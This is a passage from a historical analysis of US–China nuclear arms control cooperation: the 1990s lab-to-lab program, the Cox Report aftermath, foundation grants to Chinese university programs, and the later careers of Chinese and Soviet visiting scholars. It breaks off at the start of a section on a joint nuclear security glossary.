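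The State Department at first limited the program to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards (measures to keep nuclear material from being stolen or diverted). A committee from six agencies and White House offices reviewed the laboratories' contacts with the Chinese to ensure they fitted American policy. The Department of Energy then added several of its other laboratories, and China added the China Institute of Atomic Energy. CAEP had given Hecker a list of eight possible subjects, mostly basic science such as lasers and computational physics, and only one was about proliferation and safeguards. Hecker says the laboratories "lost the close ties" they had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

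US officials had reason to be cautious, though Hecker blames a stifling bureaucracy. They worried about Chinese espionage and about China's links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. Much of the science on CAEP's list is useful to people who design or maintain warheads, and CAEP had carried out a nuclear test during the week of Hecker's visit. Hecker thought, perhaps correctly, that cooperation in basic science would build enough trust to discuss sensitive subjects later, but this meant giving CAEP what it wanted first.

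### What the program did

The program held five main workshops in 1996 and 1997, on monitoring a test ban, protecting nuclear material, cooperative monitoring, atmospheric science and export controls. The last, held at IAPCM in August 1997, covered how American weapons scientists help their government decide which equipment to control and which export licenses to grant. Eighteen CAEP scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. According to Prindle, the US embassy valued the workshop as its only access to the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

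There is little evidence that the workshop affected Chinese export controls. China issued new rules for nuclear exports at about the same time, so the workshop cannot have done much to shape them. Two years later, Hsu found that none of the research institutes seemed to know how the government would carry out those rules or showed any interest in helping.

Another project had IAPCM and two of the American laboratories compare computer models that trace airborne radioactive material back to its source, which is one way to detect a secret nuclear test. They were to use sample problems and data from China's weather bureau.

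The Chinese turned down some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested that the two sides jointly record seismic waves from mining blasts in both countries, so that analysts could learn to tell such blasts from nuclear tests. CAEP said the work was outside its responsibilities. The Northwest Institute declined because it feared the data might help others work out the yields of past Chinese tests. The fear was reasonable, given what the Americans had already collected at Lop Nur.

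The program's biggest event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, near Beijing. The two sides equipped a vault-type room that held real nuclear material. Sensors detected intruders, and a computer controlled entry and displayed alarms. Instruments measured the material by detecting its radiation, so nobody had to open the containers, and software recorded the amounts. If an employee removed some plutonium from a container without setting off an alarm, the next measurement would not match the recorded amount. The Chinese provided the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans provided the sensors, computer and software.

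The audience was Chinese officials and managers from the nuclear industry, who would have to pay for such systems at real sites. The partners planned to install one at a working nuclear site next but never did. In 1999 a US House of Representatives committee accused China, in the Cox Report, of stealing American warhead secrets, and the program stopped. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, which the Livermore laboratory issued that September, replied that elaborate controls had been in place from the start and that the benefits were only beginning.

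All of these assessments come from people or laboratories that took part in the program, and even they describe mostly contacts, plans and one demonstration. China's civilian nuclear security improved a good deal in later years. A separate American training program, in which Chinese specialists spent long periods at American laboratories, had been contributing to this since 1984, so the four years of lab-to-lab work were a small part of the American contribution. Hecker believes the improvements spread from civilian sites to CAEP's own, but admits that the Americans could not be sure how much the military side adopted because they had lost direct contact with it.

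### How it compared with the Russian program

Hecker had hoped to copy the program that American laboratories had started with Russia's weapons institutes in 1992, but the two programs differed greatly. After the Soviet collapse, the United States feared that unpaid Russian scientists might leave and that poorly guarded material might disappear, and it spent heavily to prevent both. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China but found stable institutes that mainly lacked experience. The Chinese program had a much smaller budget, with each side paying for its own contributions and no American money going to China. Russian and American weapons scientists also met as equals, while the Chinese had far less testing experience and more to learn.

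Hecker thinks Chinese scientists most wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and organized research, and cared less about particular secrets because those go out of date. CAEP later became a modern research laboratory much like the American ones, with powerful computers and large experiments that help it maintain warheads without testing them. By December 2021 its graduate school had 1,266 students. If Hecker is right, the early visits may have helped China's weapons program even if no visitor saw a classified document. But the United States had described its methods openly, so China could have learned a good deal about them without the visits.

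### The letter

After the Cox Report, the Chinese government broke off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years, but CAEP continued to meet American academics and the US academy's committee. In January 2004, Hecker was returning from North Korea with John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist with good contacts in China's weapons program, when he stopped in Beijing to see Hu Side. Hu wanted to resume cooperation but said General Qian first needed an official letter.

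Linton Brooks, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, had already written in late 2003 that the department was willing. Qian also wanted a statement that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial," because after the Cox Report officials did not believe that the United States had gained anything. He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, then told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

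Qian had personal reasons to insist. The Chinese public had known very little about the weapons program until the media there spread the American accusations. Many people believed the accusations and concluded that the country's famous weapon designers had copied American work. Chinese scientists told Hecker that even friends and relatives seemed to think so. The government held a gala and gave out medals to restore the designers' reputations. Hu said the report had also hurt him and Qian personally. A sentence from Washington calling the cooperation legal and useful to both sides would have helped clear their names.

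Wang, relying on a 2017 article in *Science*, reports that China also demanded an apology for the Cox Report and that the Republican Congress refused to send the letter. Hecker, who discussed the letter with both Hu and Brooks, does not mention a demand for an apology and says the refusal came from within the Bush administration. His account is closer to the events, at least for the period up to 2006.

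The letter was probably not the only obstacle. In July 2004 Hu told Hecker that protecting nuclear material was not CAEP's main responsibility. CAEP wanted to collaborate on basic science, partly to improve its own research at lower cost. The Bush administration would have found that even harder to accept than the word "beneficial." A letter might therefore have restarted the program but left its purpose unsettled.

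The Obama administration did not provide the letter either, although Obama had said in 2008 that he supported resuming the laboratory exchanges. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting with less sensitive work. Civilian cooperation had already resumed on roughly that basis. The two countries held another demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in 2005, improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and planned a nuclear security training center that opened in 2016. CAEP took little part, and the Chinese participants were told not to use the term "lab-to-lab."

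### Stanford's workshops

Hecker retired from Los Alamos in 2005 and joined Lewis at Stanford, where he no longer needed General Qian's letter. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation paid for a series of meetings with Hu Side's colleagues. The meetings were held at first in both Beijing and Stanford, but after China sharply restricted foreign travel by its experts in 2013, nearly all of them were at Stanford's center at Peking University. Most of the Chinese participants came from IAPCM, and both sides brought younger specialists.

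Much of the workshops dealt with nuclear terrorism. Experts from Sandia showed how to break an attack into steps, work out what a terrorist group would need at each one, and decide where a guard or a detector would help most. Chinese participants were also interested in nuclear forensics, which traces stolen or exploded material to where it was made.

Hecker says his Chinese colleagues at first considered nuclear terrorism a foreign problem, and that it took several visits and workshops to convince them to prepare for it before the Olympics. But by Hecker's own account, Hu was already asking for help with possible terrorism at the Games in January 2004, before any of the Stanford meetings. The host of an Olympics also has plenty of reasons to worry about terrorists. The workshops may well have improved how Chinese analysts studied the problem, but the government probably would have prepared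 anyway.

Both sides gained from discussing North Korea. Hecker visited the country every year from 2004 to 2010 and saw its nuclear sites and specialists. His Chinese colleagues said they had almost no access, but they could compare what he had seen with the early years of their own program. Hecker met Hu and his colleagues after each trip, and both sides passed on what they learned to their governments. He concedes that his assessments had little effect on American policy, although he briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's.

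Hecker thinks the workshops resembled what he had originally wanted from the laboratory program. They restored regular technical conversation with IAPCM, but not visits to weapons sites or the early discussions about warhead safety and test ban verification. He also thinks they helped train younger people on both sides. The pandemic interrupted the workshops, and the last took place in 2022.

### CAEP's other partner

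While the American program was stalling, CAEP had been working with Russia. Hecker heard about this from both sides during his travels and later searched Russian publications for evidence. In May 1993 a group from one of Russia's two main weapons laboratories went to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors, and that July the head of CAEP visited Russia at the invitation of its atomic energy minister. These contacts began at about the same time as the American laboratories' work with Russia, and before Hu Side came to Los Alamos in 1994. In June 2020 CAEP's president sent medical supplies to the Russian laboratories' home cities with a letter about their long and continuing cooperation.

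Hecker concludes that cooperation between Russia and CAEP has been robust and continues today. There is good evidence that it took place, but he found very little about its size and does not know whether China paid for it. The most recent document he cites is the 2020 letter. He knows more about the subjects, which were mainly the sciences that support nuclear weapons. The cooperation apparently involved little work on security, safeguards and export controls, the topics that Washington had allowed US laboratories to discuss. US officials avoided helping CAEP with basic science by keeping it out of the American program, but CAEP could get that help from Russia.

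## Arms control programs at Chinese universities and who paid for them

China's best-informed arms control specialists worked at the weapons institutes, mostly in secret and for the government. From 1991, a few university professors tried to train specialists who could teach and publish openly. Fudan University in Shanghai and Tsinghua University in Beijing each had a small program led by a single physicist, and Peking University made several shorter attempts. American foundations, mainly Ford and MacArthur, paid for many of the workshops and courses. Most of that funding had ended by 2013.

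### Fudan

Shen Dingli earned a doctorate in physics at Fudan, spent two years at Princeton, and came back in 1991 to found the Program on Arms Control and Regional Security. Fudan University's *SHEN Dingli* (2019), his official profile, calls it China's first non-government program on the subject, though Fudan is a state university. The program belonged to Fudan's Center for American Studies, which influenced what it studied. Fudan lists its interests as American security strategy, the history of American deterrence theory, and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons. Shen taught graduate courses on nonproliferation and on science and national security. He also wrote more than 500 articles and papers, half of them published abroad, on subjects from North Korea to the European Union.

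Huo, Parmar and Perez Mena (2026), in *The Ford Foundation and the development of international relations in China*, use Ford's archives to trace some of the program's support. Ford paid for three international workshops, including one on a limited nuclear-weapon-free zone in Northeast Asia and another that continued a dialogue among China, India, Pakistan and the United States. This dialogue was apparently the Shanghai Dialogue, a Track 2 series that Shen had started in 1994.

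MacArthur gave the program five grants totaling $250,250 between 1994 and 1999. The foundation lists them under *Fudan University, Center for American Studies, Program on Arms Control*. The first two were for networking, training and publications. The other three, worth $190,000, were for general operations, so Shen could spend that money on whatever the program needed.

### Tsinghua

Li Bin, who had headed a division at IAPCM, a Chinese nuclear weapons institute, left in 1999 and set up an independent Institute of Science and Public Affairs at a small Beijing college. He did research there for about two years. According to the Nautilus Institute, the Ploughshares Fund, an American grantmaker that specializes in nuclear issues, paid for his work.

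In 2001 Li moved to Tsinghua's Institute of International Studies, which had eight full-time faculty members, and founded its Arms Control Program. *The Arms Control Program at the Institute of International Studies, Tsinghua University* (2002) describes the program after its first year. It had three resident members, three part-time researchers and four master's students. A graduate course covered analytical methods for arms control, and an undergraduate course covered science, technology and international security. Both drew students from the sciences and the social sciences.

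The program's members published about ten papers that year in Chinese and foreign journals and conference proceedings. Many were about missile defense, because the United States was preparing to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. One, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was titled "China Will Have to Respond." Members also appeared on Chinese state television and consulted with policymakers.

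Short courses reached more people than the degree program did. From 2002 to 2008 Li ran a series of arms control symposia with Ford money, and in 2008 a winter session trained scholars from nearly thirty universities. Its theme was how to teach arms control, so it should be judged by how many of those universities went on to offer a course, which Huo and colleagues do not report. They call Li's program China's first specialized training initiative, which seems too generous because Zhu Guangya had started training students in arms control physics about a decade earlier and Shen had been teaching graduate classes since 1991.

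MacArthur's grants listed under *Tsinghua University Institute of International Studies* totaled $645,000 between 2001 and 2009. More than half went to two journals of international politics. The Arms Control Program got $50,000 in 2001 and $250,000 in 2005.

### Peking University

Peking University's work on arms control was more sporadic. MacArthur's record for *Beijing University, Peking University* lists a $24,000 grant in 1996 for a research and training program on arms control and disarmament. According to the Nautilus Institute, a few years later the university had a Nuclear Policy Studies Program that worked closely with Li's independent institute.

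The most ambitious plan dates from 2005, when MacArthur gave the School of International Studies $150,000 over two years to bring scientists into a department of political scientists. The school was to create permanent and visiting posts for scientists and engineers who specialized in security, run summer workshops for science faculty, and hold introductory seminars for graduate students in science and engineering. But $150,000 doesn't pay for many permanent posts, and MacArthur's record for the school's International Security Program lists no second grant.

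MacArthur soon gave another part of the university far more money for a different purpose. In 2008 it made the Center for International and Strategic Studies a lead institution in a regional security program described in NonProfit PRO's *MacArthur Foundation Commits $68 Million to Support Regional Cooperation*. The center had received $2.1 million by 2011, according to MacArthur's entry for *Peking University, Center for International & Strategic Studies*. The last round of research was to cover Afghanistan, the South China Sea, Korea and Taiwan.

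### What professors could and couldn't do

University programs had two advantages over the weapons institutes. Their members could publish in journals that foreigners read, so anyone could check their arguments, and students could learn the subject without joining an organization that designed warheads. According to Huo and colleagues, the military and the nuclear industry also sent officials to train in programs like Li's, so universities may have taught some of the state's specialists.

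However, the professors lacked access to secret information. A professor at Fudan presumably knew no more about China's plutonium plants than one at Princeton. Li knew much more than most academics about how weapons scientists think, but he had learned it at CAEP and as a technical adviser at the test ban talks. He could teach his students analysis, but he couldn't give them that experience.

Professors also had less access to decisions. Huo and colleagues cite Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China, who ranks Chinese foreign policy institutes in three tiers by influence, with university institutes in the lowest. Some of their members have still taken part in policy discussions. Shen, for example, advised the foreign and commerce ministries.

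Huo and colleagues conclude that Ford's support gave China more trained arms control specialists and made them better at stating China's interests and taking part in negotiations. They base this on a review that Ford published in 2000, written by Peter Geithner, who had run its Beijing office. Ford was judging its own grants, and the review came out a year before Li's program began.

The foundations did not necessarily want Chinese experts to agree with Washington. When MacArthur announced its largest set of Chinese grants, in 2005, its president, Jonathan Fanton, said that China needed more scientists who could give its policymakers sound advice. A paper arguing that American missile defense would force China to respond could count as sound advice.

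### Where the money went

In 2005, the MacArthur Foundation announced seven grants totaling just over $1 million (MacArthur Foundation, 2005). Tsinghua and Peking University shared about half the money. Beihang University got $92,000 to study space debris. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association got $100,000 for work on biological weapons, and a Beijing think tank got the same amount to study nuclear smuggling. IAPCM got $200,000 for conferences and workshops.

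The Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) had been receiving MacArthur Foundation money since 1988. The foundation lists eleven grants to the institute, totaling slightly more than it gave all three universities combined for arms control.

| Recipient | MacArthur grants for arms control and related science | Years awarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPCM | 11 | 1988–2005 | $730,400 |
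| Tsinghua | 2 | 2001–2005 | $300,000 |
| Fudan | 5 | 1994–1999 | $250,250 |
| Peking University | 2 | 1996–2005 | $174,000 |

Although Zhu refused to seek money from foreign foundations, IAPCM evidently took it. The grants were mostly for conferences, travel and contact with foreign scientists, which may have been easier for Zhu's colleagues to accept than money for research. Ford also gave IAPCM's arms control program $105,000 in 2007 "for a series of international conferences, seminars and bilateral exchanges".

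Much of Ford's later money went to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which received four grants worth $600,000 between 2007 and 2013. The largest, $360,000 in 2007, was for training workshops, research and publications to educate Chinese companies about export controls on products that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Ford had earlier given the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences $70,000 for research on arms control and relations with the United States. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation gave the China Institute of International Studies $100,000 for meetings with Americans about disarmament.

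The Carnegie Corporation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation seem to have supported American organizations instead. Both helped pay for a nonproliferation project at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation. The Carnegie Corporation also supported Stanford's workshops with IAPCM. American groups generally received much larger grants. In 2006 the MacArthur Foundation gave one working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $1.2 million (MacArthur Foundation 2006), more than the seven Chinese grants from the year before combined.

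By 2007, the Americans who ran exchanges with China were worried about money. The National Committee on United States-China Relations contacted 34 American institutions for its *Survey of Programs on United States-China Relations and Security Issues* (2007), which the Ford Foundation commissioned. The number running regular bilateral dialogues had risen from 6 to 17 in three years, but foundation grants were shrinking and funders wanted more concrete results. A few Chinese institutions, nearly all in Beijing, were involved in most of the meetings. Some Americans were also getting frustrated with their Chinese partners over who should pay for what.

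### The Carnegie–Tsinghua Center

In April 2010 the Carnegie Endowment (2010) opened a joint center for global policy with Tsinghua. Its director was Paul Haenle, who had handled China policy on the White House staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Yan Xuetong, a Tsinghua professor whose work Ford had supported, headed its management board until 2020. The center held many Track 1.5 meetings, and its organizers looked for experts who knew policymakers or might return to government.

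Li joined the Carnegie Endowment (2011) the following year to work on Chinese nuclear policy in both Washington and Beijing. He kept his program at Tsinghua, and Pugwash's *Li Bin (China)* (2013) still lists him as its head. Carnegie could offer him colleagues in several countries, while the Tsinghua group had only three resident members. But the program depended heavily on Li, who now also worked for Carnegie.

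The partnership lasted at least ten years. Ford paid for a Track 1.5 dialogue at the center in 2020 and gave the center core support in 2021. By May 2023, the Carnegie Endowment was calling its operation Carnegie China, without Tsinghua's name, and Haenle had a visiting post at a university in Singapore. China had closed its borders for nearly three years during the pandemic, relations between the two governments were poor, and a 2017 law had put foreign nonprofits under police supervision. Any of these could have made a joint center harder to run, but it isn't clear that any of them ended the partnership. Li has also left the Carnegie Endowment.

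### After the grants

The MacArthur Foundation began funding nuclear work in the early 1980s, when its board included Jerome Wiesner, who had argued against missile defenses in Moscow in 1967. Kennette Benedict, who helped lead the program, mentions Wiesner first when she explains how it began in a conversation the foundation published in 2024. MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would stop funding the field. It had been giving about $20 million a year since 2015, according to Inside Philanthropy.

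MacArthur had stopped paying for the Chinese university programs long before this withdrawal, so the withdrawal did not close them. Its last grant to Fudan's program ran out around 2001, and its last to Tsinghua's around 2008. Ford's 2009 grant to Li's institute, titled *Final support for the Institute of International Studies*, ended in 2011. Its last grant to the arms control association, *For research and workshops on export control legislation*, ended in 2014. American groups lost more in 2021. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington lost $335,000 a year, more than MacArthur gave Tsinghua's Arms Control Program in total.

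Both main programs outlived their MacArthur grants, probably because Chinese state universities paid the professors' salaries. Tsinghua's was still running in late 2013, about five years after its MacArthur funding ran out, although the Ford-funded symposia had ended. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts, still lists Li as a Tsinghua professor. At Fudan, Shen has retired, and the Institute of International Studies is an official policy research partner of the Foreign Ministry for 2025 to 2027. This suggests the Chinese government has taken over some of the foundations' role there, at least for foreign policy research in general. A ministry also demands more than a foundation overseas, and scholars who depend on it have less reason to study questions it would rather avoid.

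Ford still funds Peking University, but for work on other subjects. In 2024 it gave the School of International Studies $200,000 to study China's role in global governance and development. The Washington Examiner's *Ford Foundation paid CCP allies millions to aid China's global influence operations* puts Ford's grants to the university at about $5 million since 2020 and criticizes them on the grounds that such universities work with the Chinese military. An American foundation would draw much harsher criticism if it paid for nuclear research there.

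Some American funders now pay Americans to study China's nuclear weapons. Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) features a grant to Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, to read Chinese sources and interview people in East Asia to find out why China is expanding its arsenal. In February 2026, Cunningham and a colleague won another grant, for research on nuclear risk and new technologies, from two newer funders, Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reports that the funders' consortium received 472 proposals from around the world and divided $5.4 million among 12.

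## What became of Chinese and Soviet scholars who worked at US programs

Shen Dingli and Li Bin both worked at Princeton before founding arms control programs, Shen at Fudan and Li at Tsinghua. Dozens of other Chinese and Soviet specialists spent between a few months and several years at American universities and laboratories. Many returned to weapons institutes, ministries or universities at home, and a few settled in the West. Their American hosts often credit the training for what the specialists did next, but many of the specialists were already doing well before they left home.

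### What a visitor did

Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control began inviting Chinese specialists in the early 1980s, mostly from the army and from COSTIND, the commission that oversaw weapons research. They spent a year at the center, doing research and taking part in its activities. More than 20 had come by 2000, according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral dissertation based on interviews in China. Frank von Hippel invited young Chinese scientists and scholars to Princeton, also for a year.

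The Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, runs a fellowship that is more like a course. The program began in 1991 with specialists from the former Soviet Union and added East Asians in the late 1990s. According to the center's *Visiting Fellows Program*, fellows stay about three and a half months in groups of no more than four. They attend seminars and do a research project with an adviser from the center. Fall fellows also take part in a semester-long simulated arms control negotiation. Applicants need good English, eligibility for an exchange visa and a letter from a supervisor or mentor. The center pays for some fellows' tuition, housing, health insurance and living expenses, and others may come at their own expense.

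The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, offered the shortest training. In 1989 it started a yearly summer symposium for young scientists from several countries, including China and Russia. It later held some of these meetings in Moscow and Beijing, where they lasted nine or ten days.

The Chinese government wanted longer stays. In October 1981 Louis Rosen, who ran a large particle accelerator at Los Alamos, toured China for four weeks. Vice Premier Fang Yi asked him how China could catch up with Western science. Rosen advised him to send hundreds of the brightest young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year. Fang then asked whether Los Alamos would take some. According to Hecker, Rosen realized this was the main reason for his invitation, and he persuaded Washington to agree.

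Los Alamos could host Chinese physicists at its accelerator because it was outside the lab's classified areas. Visitors from weapons institutes also had secrets to protect, so neither side could discuss how its warheads worked. But much of the physics of detecting a nuclear test or intercepting a missile is public, so visitors could do serious research on either subject without revealing secrets. Russians could even study their own country's forces. Pavel Podvig studied Russian early-warning satellites at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1990s, though such subjects later became risky for researchers in Russia.

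### Li Bin's path

Li Bin earned two physics degrees at Peking University before he went to CAEP, the nuclear weapons academy, in 1990 to study arms control. The Nautilus Institute reports that as a graduate student he worked part time at COSTIND as a technical assistant. In 1993 he joined IAPCM and switched from laser weapons to the test ban. He also joined the COSTIND group that gave technical support to China's negotiators in Geneva.

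In 1994 Li won a two-year postdoctoral fellowship run by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organization, and the MacArthur Foundation. He studied international relations at MIT in the first year. In the second, at Princeton, he resumed his work on the test ban and also studied missile defense and the spread of missiles.

Li returned to IAPCM in the summer of 1996 as a senior research fellow. China sent him to Geneva as a technical adviser for the last round of test ban negotiations, which began in late July. He had been in the United States for most of the negotiations. The officials who approved his appointment evidently did not think two years with American arms control advocates had made him unreliable.

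After the talks ended, Li set up IAPCM's arms control division. He left in 1999 and moved to Tsinghua two years later. The Carnegie Endowment lists his book *Arms Control Theories and Analysis*, and he taught graduate students much the same subject.

Medeiros names Li and Shen as two of von Hippel's first visiting fellows and says that both went on to devote their academic careers to arms control. Princeton may well have been decisive for Shen, who had trained as a physicist and founded his program as soon as he came home. But Li had chosen arms control four years before he went to America, and he was working on the test ban before he won the fellowship. He probably gained a grounding in international relations, which he needed to teach political science students and which would have been hard to get at a weapons institute. He also met Americans who could help him later. His time abroad may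 have made it easier to leave the weapons program, but he stayed for three years after his return.

### Eleven careers

The table lists specialists whose later work is at least partly public, so they are not a random sample. Biographies often omit who paid for a stay, though Li's includes this.

| Person | Home institution | American host | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Xiangli | IAPCM | Stanford | Directs arms control research at CAEP's Center for Strategic Studies |
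| Shen Longjun | IAPCM | Yale, 1983 | Directed computational physics at IAPCM |
| Sun Zuxun | China Institute of Atomic Energy | Los Alamos, 1982–83 | President of his institute |
| Pan Zhenqiang | National Defense University | Stanford, early 1980s | Led his university's arms control research |
| Zou Yunhua | COSTIND | Stanford, 1998 | Arms control specialist for the Chinese military |
| Li Bin | IAPCM | MIT and Princeton, 1994–96 | Test ban adviser, then professor at Tsinghua |
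| Shen Dingli | Fudan University | Princeton, until 1991 | Founded Fudan's program and advised ministries |
| Hui Zhang | Physics graduate in Beijing | Princeton, then Harvard, from the late 1990s | Stayed at Harvard |
| Tong Zhao | Doctoral student in the United States | Harvard, 2010s | Carnegie–Tsinghua Center in Beijing, then the Carnegie Endowment in Washington |
| Pavel Podvig | Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology | MIT, Princeton and Stanford, 1992–2010 | UN disarmament research institute in Geneva |
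| Roald Sagdeev | Space Research Institute, Moscow | University of Maryland, from 1990 | Professor at Maryland |

Six of the eleven went back to nuclear institutes or military bodies, and of these only Li later moved to a university. Shen Dingli went straight to a university. The other four ended up in the West, although Tong Zhao first worked in Beijing for several years.

The Chinese scholars in the table were more likely to go home than other Chinese scientists in America. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon 2026) reports that 83 percent of the Chinese who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. But most doctoral students have no job waiting for them in China, while Sun Xiangli and Pan Zhenqiang had employers who expected them back. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies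 has also required its fellows to be full-time professionals. The high rate of return is therefore weak evidence of what the visitors thought of the United States or of their own government.

The results of Sun Zuxun's visits are the easiest to trace. After a year of physics at the Los Alamos accelerator, he came back several times to learn about nuclear safeguards. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long safeguards visits to American laboratories. Hecker says that this group, led by Sun, formed the foundation of China's safeguards system and set up material accounting at the country's first two nuclear power plants, Qinshan and Daya Bay. China had joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and needed people who could do this work, which made it much more likely to use the scientists' training.

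Sagdeev was already a leader of the Committee of Soviet Scientists before he moved to Maryland, and any influence he had on Soviet policy also came before the move, so he was not a typical visiting scholar.

Podvig moved abroad gradually. In August 1991 he joined the arms control center at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. His CV lists research fellowships at MIT in 1992, 1994 and 1997, and work at Princeton for most of the period from September 2000 to July 2004. He kept his Moscow position throughout and taught there in 2002 and 2003. In August 2004 he gave it up and went to Stanford, where he was acting associate director for research in 2008 and 2009. He started at the UN institute as a consultant in 2011.

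His Moscow colleague Anatoli Diakov directed the center. Another colleague, Eugene Miasnikov, wrote his dissertation on how laser light travels through seawater, joined the center in 1992, and became known for his work on detecting submarines. According to armscontrol.ru's *Eugene Miasnikov, Ph.D*, he became director in 2011 and left in 2016. The page doesn't mention an American fellowship, but he published an article in an MIT bulletin in the winter of 1992–93 and may have spent time at MIT.

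Both men did well in the field while working in Moscow. In 2008 the American Physical Society gave Diakov and Podvig a joint award for establishing a center for the scientific study of arms control and for "courage in supporting open discussion" of security in Russia. Miasnikov became an associate editor of *Science & Global Security*, the journal that Podvig helps edit. They still had contact with Americans, since they published in American journals and went to international meetings. But their careers suggest that a Russian specialist could become well known abroad without moving there.

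### The people missing from the table

Nobody seems to have published a full list of Chinese or Soviet visitors. Medeiros gives totals for Stanford and the summer symposium but few names. Sun Xiangli is easy to find because she wrote a book and meets foreigners. A visitor who went home to a classified job, or gave up arms control for business, would leave no such trace.

Records of dialogues don't supply the missing information. Pacific Forum's (2024) list of Chinese participants gives Wu Riqiang's post at Renmin University in Beijing but not where he trained. It names the scholars but lists the officials from the Foreign Ministry's arms control department and a military university only as "representatives." Anyone trying to find out whether American training affected Chinese policy would most want to trace these officials.

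Even a full list of these scholars would not show how much the programs helped their careers, because employers and hosts chose people who already looked promising. Zou Yunhua was Zhu Guangya's assistant when the talks between American and Chinese weapons scientists began in 1988, ten years before she went to Stanford. Li was already supporting the test ban negotiators. Fang Yi was looking for places for China's best young scientists, who would presumably have done well anyway. A fair test would compare visitors with equally promising colleagues who applied but did not get a place, but no such study appears to exist.

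Medeiros describes people who learned arms control without an American fellowship. The Foreign Ministry set up a disarmament division in 1982 with five officials, and he calls it the training ground for the ministry's first generation of arms control experts. Sha Zukang, China's leading arms control diplomat in the late 1990s, rose through that division in the 1980s, long before Monterey took Chinese diplomats. The army's intelligence department sent more than twenty officers to serve in China's delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva, about as many people as Stanford had hosted by 2000. Pan Zhenqiang served in Geneva in 1982 and spent a year at Stanford around the same time, so it is impossible to say which mattered more to his career.

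### What Medeiros's interviews show

Medeiros interviewed Chinese officials, officers and scholars, mostly in Beijing in 2000 and 2001, and later published a book on the same subject, *Reluctant Restraint*. Rising Powers Initiative's *Medeiros, Evan* summarizes the book as arguing that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in China's turn toward nonproliferation. His dissertation makes a more modest claim about how China got its arms control specialists. He argues that this happened mainly because China began taking part in international negotiations around 1980 and immediately needed people who understood them, with American policy and exchanges in a "supporting role".

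Medeiros's evidence on training is still the most systematic available. Chinese officials who had spent a year at Stanford told him it had been very important in introducing them to Western thinking about arms control. Many of the first Stanford fellows went on to start arms control research at places such as the National Defense University and COSTIND's information center. Almost 50 young Chinese had attended the summer symposium by 2001, and its alumni worked in most of the government agencies involved in arms control. Medeiros had to keep his Chinese sources anonymous, and people tend to speak well of a fellowship when an American asks about it, so the fellows' later jobs are more reliable evidence than their praise.

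From 1999, Monterey took four staff members a year from the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. By June 2002, when Medeiros finished his dissertation, some of them were division directors and had leading roles in Chinese delegations. The ministry was probably sending people it already planned to promote, since a course of three or four months can hardly explain such quick promotions.

Pan says that many of the department's diplomats trained in the United States, but he gives no figure. He works at the Monterey center, and Medeiros worked there while writing his dissertation, so both had some reason to think well of the program. The claim is still plausible, because the department had about 40 officials when the ministry created it in 1997, and Monterey, at four people a year, could have trained that many in a decade.

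The pace seems to have slowed later. *Fellows from Asia, Africa, and South America Undergo Nonproliferation Training at CNS* (Kalinina-Pohl, 2017) lists one Chinese diplomat in a group of four: Li Nan, a third secretary in the department's Strategic Security Division. There were also Chinese participants in the fall 2018 group (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Fall 2018 Visiting Fellows Complete Nonproliferation Training at CNS*, 2018) and the fall 2019 group. "Many" may well be right, but for most of these diplomats "trained" probably means a single semester.

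Medeiros also looked for evidence that the exchanges changed what Chinese specialists worked on. He warns that such influence is hard to document and that most of the evidence is anecdotal or inferred from timing. His most interesting case is theater missile defense, which protects a region against shorter-range missiles. An effective interceptor of this kind might also stop some long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited defenses against those. Scientists from MIT and the Union of Concerned Scientists explained this problem to Chinese colleagues in the 1990s. Many of the Chinese scientists who studied missile defense had attended the summer symposium, and their papers made similar arguments.

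According to Medeiros, Chinese scientists worried about missile defense systems before arms control specialists in the army or the Foreign Ministry did. The Americans encouraged the scientists to raise the issue with the ministry, which they did in the mid-1990s. In 1996 the ministry made its first public comment on the dangers of theater missile defense. Medeiros heard about the lobbying from staff of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had heard about it from Chinese aerospace experts, so the evidence is secondhand and comes from people who may want some of the credit.

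China would very likely have objected anyway, as it had to Reagan's missile defense program. The American scientists may have led it to object sooner and with stronger technical arguments. If so, the training worked against the policy of the US government, which was developing these defenses at the time.

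## Translation problems and the joint glossaries

American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting since 1988 with the help of interpreters and a few bilingual members, but they still understood some terms differently. In April 2006 they agreed to write a glossary. The National Academies published the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* in 2008, with about 1,000 terms. It cleared up some misunderstandings but still contains a few of the problems it was meant to solve.

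### How the two sides wrote it

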